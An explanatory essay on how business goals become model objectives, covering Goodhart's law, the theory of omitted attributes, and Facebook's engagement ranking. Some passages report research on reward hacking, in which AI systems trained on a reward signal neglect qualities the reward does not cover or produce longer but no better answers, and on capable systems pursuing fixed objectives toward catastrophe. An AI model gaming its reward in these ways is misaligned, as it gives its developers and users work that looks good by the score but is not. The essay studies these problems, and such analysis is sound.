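# Business metrics, wider harms and small modelling errors in deployed machine learning

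## How a business goal becomes something a model optimises

Machine learning is a way of building software that works out its rules from past examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The result, a model, takes in facts about a case and outputs a prediction. Companies use models to order the posts in a social media feed, price houses, screen loan applicants, pick patients for extra care and answer customers' questions. They usually do so to raise a business metric, which is a quantity a company tracks to judge its success, such as revenue, the time users spend on the product or the number of people who come back each day.

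Business metrics miss much of the harm these systems do. A feed can raise time spent and leave its users feeling worse, and the victim of a false post may not have an account. Economists call such effects externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on someone other than the party making the decision, as when a factory pollutes a river for the people downstream. A related problem arises inside the models, where a wrong label, a missing category or a corrupted data stream can look minor in testing but do serious damage once a company acts on the predictions.

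### An old worry about targets

Concern about metrics is older than machine learning. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020), Thomas and Uminsky trace it to the early 1970s, when central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by controlling another quantity that had moved with it. In most cases the relationship stopped holding. The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in 1975, and the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target is now called Goodhart's law. Thomas and Uminsky also draw on research into public services. In the 2000s, some English hospitals under pressure to shorten waits in emergency departments cancelled scheduled operations to move staff there.

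They think machine learning makes the problem worse because it cannot work without a target. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until some measure of error is as small as possible. Their review grew out of Thomas's 2019 blog post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, which has the clearest examples of proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what one cares about. Websites count clicks to learn what people like, school systems use pupils' test scores to find good teachers, and people who want to know about crime count arrests.

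The post and the review both collect failures, so they show that the damage happens but give little idea of how often. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, takes a more relaxed view. It tells teams not to agonise over what to optimise first, because early in a project nearly every metric rises, including the ones nobody is optimising. Conflicts come later, when the easy gains have run out and one metric starts to fall as another rises. This reassurance applies only to effects that somebody measures.

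Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, examine the choices people make before any optimising starts. An optimisation problem needs a set of possible decisions, an objective to maximise or minimise, and usually some constraints. Whoever chooses these also decides whose interests count. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision can be "optimal" if the person setting up the problem narrows the options enough and defines the objective to favour it. In a company, several people set up the problem in turn.

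### From goal to launch

A company that runs a social feed may want its users to value the product, but it has no direct record of whether they do. Executives usually first translate the goal into a business metric, such as the number of people who open the app on a given day, on the theory that people return to things they value. Companies in other industries do the same. The textbook chapter *Setting and Measuring Goals* describes a company that supplies chatbots to lawyers and uses the number of attorneys with a licence as a proxy for future profit. Google took hours of viewing on YouTube as a sign that viewers were happier with what they found. A count of daily users doesn't record why people visit, so someone who returns out of habit, or to see whether an argument has got worse, counts the same as someone who is glad to be there. It also leaves out people who never open the app.

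Daily visits still can't be used to rank posts, because nobody can tell which post brought a person back. Zinkevich advises teams to train on behaviour, such as a click or a download, that engineers can observe directly and attribute to something the system did, and to keep next-day visits for later tests. He tells them not to have the model infer whether users are happy or whether the product improves their lives, which he considers important but too hard to measure. So the data science team chooses a target label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. For the feed, it might be whether a user liked a post, with a second label for comments. Neither label shows whether a user read a post without reacting to it, or changed their mind about it the next morning.

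For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care and found that they made labels out of whatever data they already had. The interviewees weighed validity, or whether the label captures what they wanted to measure, against simplicity, cost, ease of prediction and ease of moving the model to a new setting. They tended to compromise on validity. Several held to a fixed minimum for predictive performance, and the researchers suspect this is because performance, unlike validity, can be expressed as a single number. One interviewee had built a richer measure of student "engagement" from several outcomes but did not use it in practice, because engineers and product managers distrusted it whenever it contradicted their hopes for a new feature. The sample is small and drawn from the researchers' own professional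 networks, but the pattern fits what others have observed inside a company.

The third translation produces an objective, the quantity that engineers set training or ranking to maximise or minimise. A feed has at least two. Training minimises the error in predicting likes and comments, and ranking maximises a score that combines those predictions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, where the core of the ranking formula was typically a weighted sum of predicted actions. Real formulas often have hundreds of further terms. The ranking team generally sets the weights, but the workshop's participants had no agreed way to work out which weights keep users coming back in the long run.

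Users rarely have a say in how a business goal becomes a model's objective, and when they do, it comes late. In *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, published by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose funders include Facebook and Google, Jonathan Stray reconstructs a change that Facebook made to its feed around 2018. Managers chose "meaningful social interactions" as a stand-in for well-being. The company then asked a panel of thousands of users which content they had found meaningful and used their answers as labels to train a model. Nobody had asked users whether meaningful social interactions were the right thing to pursue.

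A company turns a model's scores into decisions by acting on them. A feed shows the highest-scoring posts first. A lender or hospital more often uses a decision threshold, a cut-off above which a case gets one treatment and below which it gets another. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how one such threshold came about. During six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, they followed a project at a firm they call CarCorp, which sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want a loan. The project manager wanted better "lead quality", and the business team considered a lead good if a dealer would finance it. Few dealers shared their lending decisions, so the teams turned to credit scores, which they had for about a tenth of the leads and only as ranges. Business analysts then recalled that approval becomes much more likely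 above a score of 500, and the task became predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500.

The models did little better than chance, and the company halted the project. If it had worked, people with credit scores below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even though dealers may have financed people like them before. Passi and Barocas did not hear the teams debate the ethics of the change. They also do not say the earlier plan was better. Matching people to dealers based on past approvals would have carried forward any biases the dealers already had.

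The company then runs an A/B test, giving randomly chosen users different versions of the product and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues say such tests typically run for one or two weeks before a launch, while teams may have separate goals that they check over six to twelve months against a group of users who never received the new features. The short test misses slow effects. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. A two-week test would probably have recorded a loss. Even the long-running experiments that platforms described at the workshop, which compared ranked feeds with chronological ones, measured effects only on the viewer, not on the people who write the posts or on the viewer's peers.

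Product managers and engineers then meet to decide on the launch. Zinkevich describes an engineer, Alice, whose new feature makes a model better at predicting app installs. Installs rise in the live test, but daily active users fall by 5%, so the group rejects the launch. This is the one point in the chain where people routinely look at several metrics together, and some companies use it to enforce guardrail metrics, quantities that must not worsen beyond a set limit. But the metrics Zinkevich expects them to consider are engagement, active users, revenue and advertisers' return on their spending, so a harm that affects none of these will not stop a launch.

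### Two posts and a missing term

A small example, with invented numbers, puts the whole chain in one place. A feed scores each post by the formula

score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(comment)

where P(like) is the model's estimate of the probability that this user will like the post. Comments get the larger weight because the company believes that people who make an effort come back more often, which is also what the platform staff at the workshop reported. Suppose the company later adds a third term, −10 × P(regret), for the probability that the user will wish they had not seen the post.

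| | P(like) | P(comment) | Score | P(regret) | Score with regret term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The feed shows B under the first formula and A under the second. The model's predictions about likes and comments are the same in both cases and may be perfectly accurate.

The weight of 10 is a judgement, and the order of the posts depends on it. At a weight of 5 the posts tie at 0.14 each, so anyone who thinks a regretted view cancels more than five likes will want A on top. Data about likes can't settle whether that person is right. The probability of regret is also hard to estimate. The company would have to survey some users and predict the answers of the rest, and one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers.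 That is a fair reason for caution about the term, but leaving it out is also a judgement, because it gives regret a weight of zero.

Suppose the company runs an A/B test in which the old feed ranks by likes alone and shows A, while the new one uses the first formula and shows B. For every thousand views, the weighted total of likes and comments rises 60%, from 150 to 240. Regretted views rise from 2 to 20 per thousand, but the results page doesn't report them. The results will favour a launch however many users the company enrols, because neither the test nor the formula counts regretted views.

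Leaving facts out of a model can do the same damage as leaving a harm out of its objective. Suppose the company does include the regret term, but it surveyed only long-standing users, who have learned not to be bothered by posts like B. The model then estimates the regret for B at 0.002 instead of 0.02. B scores 0.22 against 0.13 for A, and the feed shows B again, even though the objective is sound. If the company checks the model against answers from the same survey, the estimate will look accurate. Passi and Barocas point out that when the training and test data contain the same mislabelling, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes. Likewise, a test that omits the same harm as the objective cannot reveal that omission.

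People sometimes catch such an error by thinking about where the data came from. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues had a model that accurately predicted the results of tests for coeliac disease. The data scientist then realised that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already seemed ill, whereas the clinic meant to use the model on everyone who came in. The team could not have seen this from the accuracy figure. They found no workaround and dropped the project.

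### Omissions that nobody noticed and omissions that somebody chose

The regret term may be missing because nobody thought of it, or because an analyst proposed it, someone worked out how many comments would be lost, and a manager said no. Laufer and colleagues call the first kind of omission careless and the second deliberate. In their example, a shirt maker chooses a textile supplier by minimising cost and ends up with a factory where conditions are dangerous. The formula is the same whether or not the designer knew about the dangerous conditions, so telling the two cases apart requires emails, meeting notes or testimony.

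The line between them can also move. Once staff have seen evidence of a harm, a formula that began as an oversight stays in use because people decided to keep it. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, sort the causes a little differently, into ignorance, error and a preference for short-term goals. Their remedy has the same form as the regret term. If f(x) is the cost of a decision x by the company's own lights, they would have it minimise

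f(x) + γE⁻(x) − δE⁺(x)

where E⁻ is the harm to outsiders, E⁺ is the benefit to them, and the weights γ and δ are positive numbers. The notation is easy to write down. Someone still has to notice the harm, measure it and agree on γ, and the company has little reason to volunteer a large one.

### Whose loss it is

That reluctance depends on who gets hurt. In the example, the regret falls on users, who are the company's customers or at least its audience. Some of them will eventually leave, so the company bears part of their loss. The rest is an externality in the sense defined above. Some economists would reserve the word for harm to people outside the transaction, but Nokhiz and colleagues allow that insiders can also suffer externalities when an organisation fails to take their interests into account.

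Non-users have less leverage. Ride-sharing services, an example Stray mentions, may cause traffic jams for people who never order a ride. Those people have no account to close and do not appear in A/B tests or surveys of riders. If post B were a false rumour about a local shopkeeper, the shopkeeper would be in the same position, and even the regret term would help only to the extent that readers regretted seeing it.

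Sometimes optimising a poor metric also hurts the company. Thomas and Uminsky describe the American bank Wells Fargo, which treated cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, as a measure of long-term relationships. Employees under intense pressure to raise the number opened 3.5 million fraudulent deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent. This harmed the customers and damaged the relationships the metric was supposed to measure, so a company in that position has a selfish reason to look for a better proxy. The company in the traffic jam example has no such reason, because even a perfect measure of its long-run profit would leave out most of the harm to other drivers.

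## Why optimising an incomplete objective damages what it leaves out

Optimising a feed for a score that has no term for users' regret often increases that regret, because the feed has limited slots and its users have limited hours. Raising whatever the score includes takes some of that space and time from everything else. Economists set out this argument for employees in 1991, and computer scientists have since proved a version of it for AI systems. Its assumptions hold well for some businesses and badly for others.

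### Four ways a measure stops tracking a goal

Goodhart originally claimed that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". This claim does not explain why the regularity collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. In each, somebody relies on a metric, hoping to advance a goal.

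*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose the metric equals the goal plus random noise. The highest-scoring options tend to be both good and lucky, so their true value tends to be lower than their score. If the goal and the noise both follow a bell curve and vary equally, an option that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. A company that tests fifty button designs and launches the one with the biggest measured rise in sales will usually see a smaller rise afterwards. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact metric can avoid this effect, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart to overcome, since Bayesian statistics can correct for the expected luck.

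*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation moves a system outside the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between the metric and the goal. A streaming service may find that customers who watch ten hours a week are happier than those who watch two, then push people towards forty, where the pattern may not hold. This is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the observed range.

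*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone acts on a correlation that has some other cause. Customers who switch on notifications may stay longer because they already liked the product. If so, switching notifications on for everybody won't make the others stay. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned score, gives a similar example. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so optimising against a score that has come to depend on length will produce longer answers that are no better.

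*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding them. A marketplace that ranks sellers by star rating gives them a reason to buy fake reviews. The fraudulent accounts at Wells Fargo are another example.

Pushing a metric too far can either waste effort or do damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law. They prove that which one occurs depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal. A long tail, meaning that very large gaps are rare but not vanishingly so, makes damage more likely.

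These categories describe how a metric diverges from a goal, but they don't explain why the things the metric omits should get worse rather than drift up or down at random. For that to happen, the measured and unmeasured things have to compete for limited resources.

### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how an employee's tasks compete for effort, starting with a debate about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, piece rates can lead factory workers to produce more at lower quality or to neglect the machines.

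In the central version of the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the burden of the work depends only on total effort. Pay equals α × (measured performance) + β, where α is the strength of the incentive and β is a flat wage. Raising α increases the pay for an hour on the measured task, so an hour on anything else means more lost pay. The worker therefore shifts effort toward the measured task, even without disliking the others.

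Rewarding only the measurable part of a job can make the whole job worthless. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and cares about both punctuality and attention to detail, but only punctuality can be measured for a contract. The job is worthless without some attention to detail, and the builder doesn't mind doing a certain amount of work for a flat fee. With no bonus, the builder is willing to split that work however the homeowner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all the effort into punctuality and the job is worth nothing. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the homeowner can measure lateness and the builder would respond strongly to the money.

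Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why bonuses are rarer than simpler theories predict. They point to fast food chains, where franchise owners keep at least 90% of sales after royalties while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its long-term value, but a manager on commission wouldn't. The pattern fits the theory but isn't a clean test of it.

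A flat wage works because the builder takes some care without a bonus. A feed's ranking formula has no such reserve of goodwill, and a quantity with no term in it has no direct influence on the order of the posts. Language models may be somewhere in between. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI systems trained on a reward signal, the score that tells a model in training which of its responses to make more likely. They treat such a system as if it gave each quality of its work the weight

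λr + (1 − λ)w if the reward signal covers that quality, and (1 − λ)w if it does not

where w is how much the designer cares about the quality, r is its weight in the reward, and λ (between 0 and 1) is how far behaviour follows the reward. With λ = 0.8 and every other weight equal to 1, a covered quality keeps its full weight and an uncovered one keeps a fifth. Given limited effort and diminishing returns, uncovered qualities then get less effort than the designer would choose.

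This conclusion is nearly built into the assumptions, since uncovered qualities start with the lower weight. More usefully, developers can divide each quality's weight, r, by w before release to see which qualities are most at risk. They can calculate r from the reward model, but w has to come from experts or users, so the list will miss any quality that nobody thought to ask about. Wang and Huang expect the gaps to widen as systems use more tools, because the number of ways tools can interact grows much faster than the number of tools. Going from ten tools to twenty, for example, raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

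### The theorem on missing attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model how much damage an incomplete objective can do. In their model, the world has L attributes that people value, and more of each is better. True utility, U, depends on all of them, but the system's objective, the proxy utility, depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The attributes share a limited resource, represented by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 that determines which states of the world s are possible. C rises with every attribute, so once the limit binds, getting more of one attribute means giving up some of another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

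"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a content recommendation system. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, the objective that the system optimises. In the simulation, the proxy keeps rising, while true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. True utility eventually falls whichever two attributes the designers include.

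If no attribute can go below zero and the proxy is a simple sum, fully optimising the proxy brings revenue and engagement quality to about 7.1 each and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The best possible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above it, the system could lower that attribute slightly, spend the freed resource on something in the proxy and score higher, so it wouldn't have finished. This need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. Their main theorem has two conditions under which it is one:

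1. For any level of true utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the resource limit or pushes true utility below the level. (The floors don't count for this condition.)
2. At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

Then, for any level of utility, complete optimisation of the proxy pushes true utility below it if the floor is low enough. In this sense, true utility can fall without limit. The result holds whichever attributes the designers choose, as long as they leave at least one out, and whatever method the system uses to optimise. The compactness condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy and a path of optimisation for which the conclusion does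 not hold.

Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra true utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra resource it uses. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and U and C meet some technical requirements, the compactness condition holds. The last units of revenue then add very little true utility, while the well-being they displace matters at least as much as before.

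The theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is less alarming than it sounds. In 2020, a reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, summarised the theorem as saying roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if arbitrarily bad states exist. The meta-review also included a doubt about how far the results apply to current systems. That doubt seems right about the unlimited fall, because no company optimises a feed to its mathematical limit. The rise followed by a fall is more relevant to companies, and it doesn't require such extreme optimisation.

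### A worked example

Suppose the first screen of a feed has ten slots. On average, x of them go to posts that attract comments and y go to posts that people find useful but rarely react to, so x + y = 10. The true value is the sum of the natural logarithms, ln(x) + ln(y), so each kind of post has diminishing returns. The proxy counts only x.

| x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
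| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Moving from (2, 8) to (5, 5) raises both the proxy and true value. Moving on to (9, 1) raises the proxy by another 4 but leaves true value lower than at the start. As slots move from y to x, true value changes at a rate of 1/x − 1/y. This rate is +0.375 at (2, 8), zero at the turning point (5, 5) and about −0.89 at (9, 1).

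This is why early results can look good. At (2, 8) the feed has too few posts that people want to discuss, so a company that surveys its users after the first few launches will find them happier. It may reasonably conclude that comments are a sound proxy and stop paying for surveys. This early period fits Zinkevich's advice that nearly every metric rises at the start of a project.

The decline between x = 5 and x = 8 is easier to miss. Each launch in that range makes the feed worse, but the feed is still better than the original version. A yearly comparison with the original would show an improvement until x passes 8. Comparing each launch with the version just before it would show the decline, but only if the test measured true value.

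Below y = 0.1, true value keeps falling without limit because ln(y) tends to minus infinity as y approaches zero. The theorem differs slightly in that true value falls without limit because attributes can themselves keep falling.

### The proposed remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies and then combine them. One is to forbid the system to change the omitted attributes. If the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. In the slot example this rule would block every launch, since the screen is already full and x can't grow unless y shrinks. The rule helps only when there is slack, or when the proxy contains several attributes that the system can trade against one another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also admit that protecting a large set of unlisted attributes is hard. In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) proposes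 that before optimising, designers state how far ahead they are counting consequences, whose interests they are counting and which losses nobody can undo. This might help them find the omitted attributes sooner.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. People inspect the state of the world at regular intervals, then give the system a new proxy or switch it off. Each new proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. In the slot example, the sensitivities are 1/x and 1/y, so the company would optimise x until x reached 5 and then stop. If the company had started at (9, 1), it would have optimised y.

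This works only if the system moves slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste resources. If it could waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x, and the safest course would be to switch it off at once. The combined remedy lets the system trade only the most and least sensitive attributes in each round and keeps everything else fixed. Under further assumptions about the shapes of U and C, this reaches the best possible state.

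All of this requires a good deal of knowledge. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Neth objects that working out sensitivities means measuring true utility, and that people use proxies precisely because they can't measure it.

### Where the argument weakens

Sometimes the omitted attribute rises with the proxy. A shop that speeds up its website sells more and also wastes less of its customers' time. Economists call two tasks complements when effort on one lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other, and substitutes when it raises that cost, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus makes the difference explicit. Leaving aside a correction for risk, it is

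B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, C₁₂ is how much effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task's own marginal cost rises. With substitutes, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. With complements it is negative, so the bonus should be larger than if the unmeasured task didn't exist. If drilling basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, paying teachers by test scores would be a much better idea.

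The argument also fails if the attributes don't share a resource. If x could grow in the slot example without displacing anything, moving from (2, 8) to (9, 8) would raise true value from 2.77 to 4.28, and optimising the proxy would do no harm. Attributes do share a resource in a social feed, where a post in the top slot keeps another post out of it, and in a hospital with a fixed number of nurses.

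However, a shared resource leads to harm only if the omitted thing matters enough, at least once it has become scarce. In Neth's example, true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y can't exceed 5. Moving one unit from x to y subtracts 1 from true utility and adds 2, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility.

Finally, a company may optimise only mildly or stop early. In the slot example, it comes out ahead if it stops anywhere between 2 and 8. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) finds something similar for AI systems far more capable than a ranking model. Under its conditions, a fixed objective that rewards outcomes leads to catastrophe if the system is capable enough, whereas random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. But in the slot example, the proxy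 rises just as steadily from 5 to 6 as from 4 to 5, so a company that watches only the proxy cannot tell when to stop.

### If every decision needs a proxy

A manager could accept all of this and still object that giving up proxies would mean giving up on most decisions, because nobody can write down everything that matters about a product, let alone weigh it. Neth largely agrees, since proxies are useful when true values are too complicated to measure, and optimising one can improve things in the short run. Neth criticises maximising a fixed proxy indefinitely, and tries to state more exactly when that goes wrong.

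Neth thinks Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can hold when optimisation does no harm. In one example, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Starting from (2, 2), maximising x reduces y to zero but raises true utility slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. The lower limit on y prevents a worse result. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. There may well be a limit to how bad a product can get for its users, but optimising a proxy can still make it worse.

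Neth replaces compactness with two conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then can't reach a best possible state, because it drives all the omitted attributes to their floors. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than the present one. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would.

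Actual Balance is a better test for a company than compactness, because people who know the product can discuss it without mathematics. For the ten-slot feed, the question is whether a screen with no useful posts would be worse than today's screen, however many comments it attracted. Most people could answer that, but would find it much harder to say whether true utility is unbounded.

The conditions also suggest how much a company should pay for better measurement. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the gap between the highest possible true utility and the true utility that results from maximising the proxy. In the example with the 2^x + 2^y limit, true utility peaks at 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32, and the loss is about 2.4. Finding and maximising true utility is therefore worth it if doing so costs less than 2.4 units of utility. Whether maximising the proxy improves on the present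 depends on where the company starts. A company at (3, 3) ends up about 1.75 worse off, while one at (2, 2) gains 0.25.

These results describe where optimisation ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. Neth's most practical suggestion is to optimise the best available proxy, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better one. This needs much less information than tracking every sensitivity, but someone still has to know whether true utility is rising or falling. The effects may be delayed, and unrelated events may cause a decline. An A/B test helps to separate out unrelated events, but only for effects that appear during the test and are measured.

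### Forecasting when the gains will fade

Some recent work tries to estimate the benefit to people before the optimising begins. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start with a sample of items, such as summaries of news articles, that several people have each rated. They then calculate what would happen to the average human rating if a company shifted the mix towards items with high proxy scores. They measure the strength of the shift by d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For small shifts, the gain in human ratings is approximately

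A√d + Bd

A is larger when the proxy tracks human ratings more closely. B measures how the benefit changes as the mix concentrates on the highest-scoring items. When A is positive and B is negative, the gains flatten as the shift grows. With invented values of A = 1 and B = −1, a shift of d = 0.01 produces a gain of 0.09, and a shift ten times as large produces a gain of only about 0.22.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B on 30% of the items in each data set and tested the forecast on the rest. For summaries, a shift of d = 0.10 raised human ratings by 0.215 on average. The full forecast was off by 0.017, and a forecast using A alone was off by 0.031. For machine translations, the average gain was 0.85, with errors of 0.085 for the full forecast and 0.13 for A alone. Measuring the curve in the rated sample and assuming the other items would behave the same way worked about as well. Much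 of the benefit therefore seems to come from collecting the ratings, which takes fairly little work, since a second opinion on 300 items requires 300 more judgements.

The forecast covers only gentle optimisation. A common way to improve a language model's output is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Even with two answers, this usually goes beyond the range that Choi and colleagues checked. When they trained a small language model on proxy scores, the gain was about half what an ideal shift of the same size would have achieved, and a second model, not people, judged that gain. They also warn that a negative B indicates flattening and does not predict a decline. In the slot example, a forecast like this might show the gains slowing as x approaches 5, but the company couldn't use it to predict how bad things would be at 9. The forecast also depends on what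 the raters judge. People who rate a news summary for clarity may never consider whether it is unfair to the person it describes.

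## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

A social media feed works much like the ten-slot screen in the previous section, with a score that mostly counts engagement (the clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time that a post attracts). Leaked Facebook documents describe serious side effects of ranking posts this way, while experiments on users have mostly found small ones. Much of this gap arises because Facebook's staff were watching the people who write posts, while the experiments followed the people who read them.

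### How a post reaches the top

Each time someone opens the app, a typical system goes through the same steps:

1. It gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and, on most large platforms, from strangers.
2. It scores each post as in the two-post example, adding up a model's weighted probabilities for likes, comments and other actions, and shows the highest scores first.
3. It logs what the user does, including scrolling past.
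4. Engineers retrain the model on those logs, and the cycle starts again.

In April 2023 Twitter, which became X that July, predicted ten user actions, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Facebook's more elaborate system drew on more than 10,000 variables, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of reporting by the Washington Post. An average post scored a few hundred points, but some scored more than a billion.

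A feed ranked by predicted engagement looks very different from a list of recent posts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that each of several hundred users would see in X's ranked and chronological feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists were 27% more common.

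### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Likes, comments and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017, and the company's data scientists never fully worked out why. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the shift to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) described earlier, which would favour contact between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people than contact with one another. He expected the change to reduce time spent on the site. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report on leaked documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe the decline in engagement as a second, less public motive. The two motives are compatible. One employee said in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

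The team had little more than a month to choose the weights. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an account of the internal notes for CNN, describes how they did it. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that had given some people extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts those people would write. The points for the first half of 2018 were:

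| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for closeness, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Text counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). The formula did not account for tone, so a stranger's insult of five different words scored 9 points, as much as nine likes before any adjustment for closeness.

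The change mostly worked by the company's measures. Comments fell more slowly, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and politicians adapted quickly. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that autumn about a post listing things white people are guilty of saying. The post had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed struggled to find readers for its articles on animals and self-care. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

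These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. But Facebook's data partly supported them. In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed.

One of the repairs staff proposed was to stop boosting posts that were likely to be reshared in long chains. Early tests on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She reported that he was open to testing, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI had become a guardrail metric, and it was an obstacle to a change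 meant to reduce harm.

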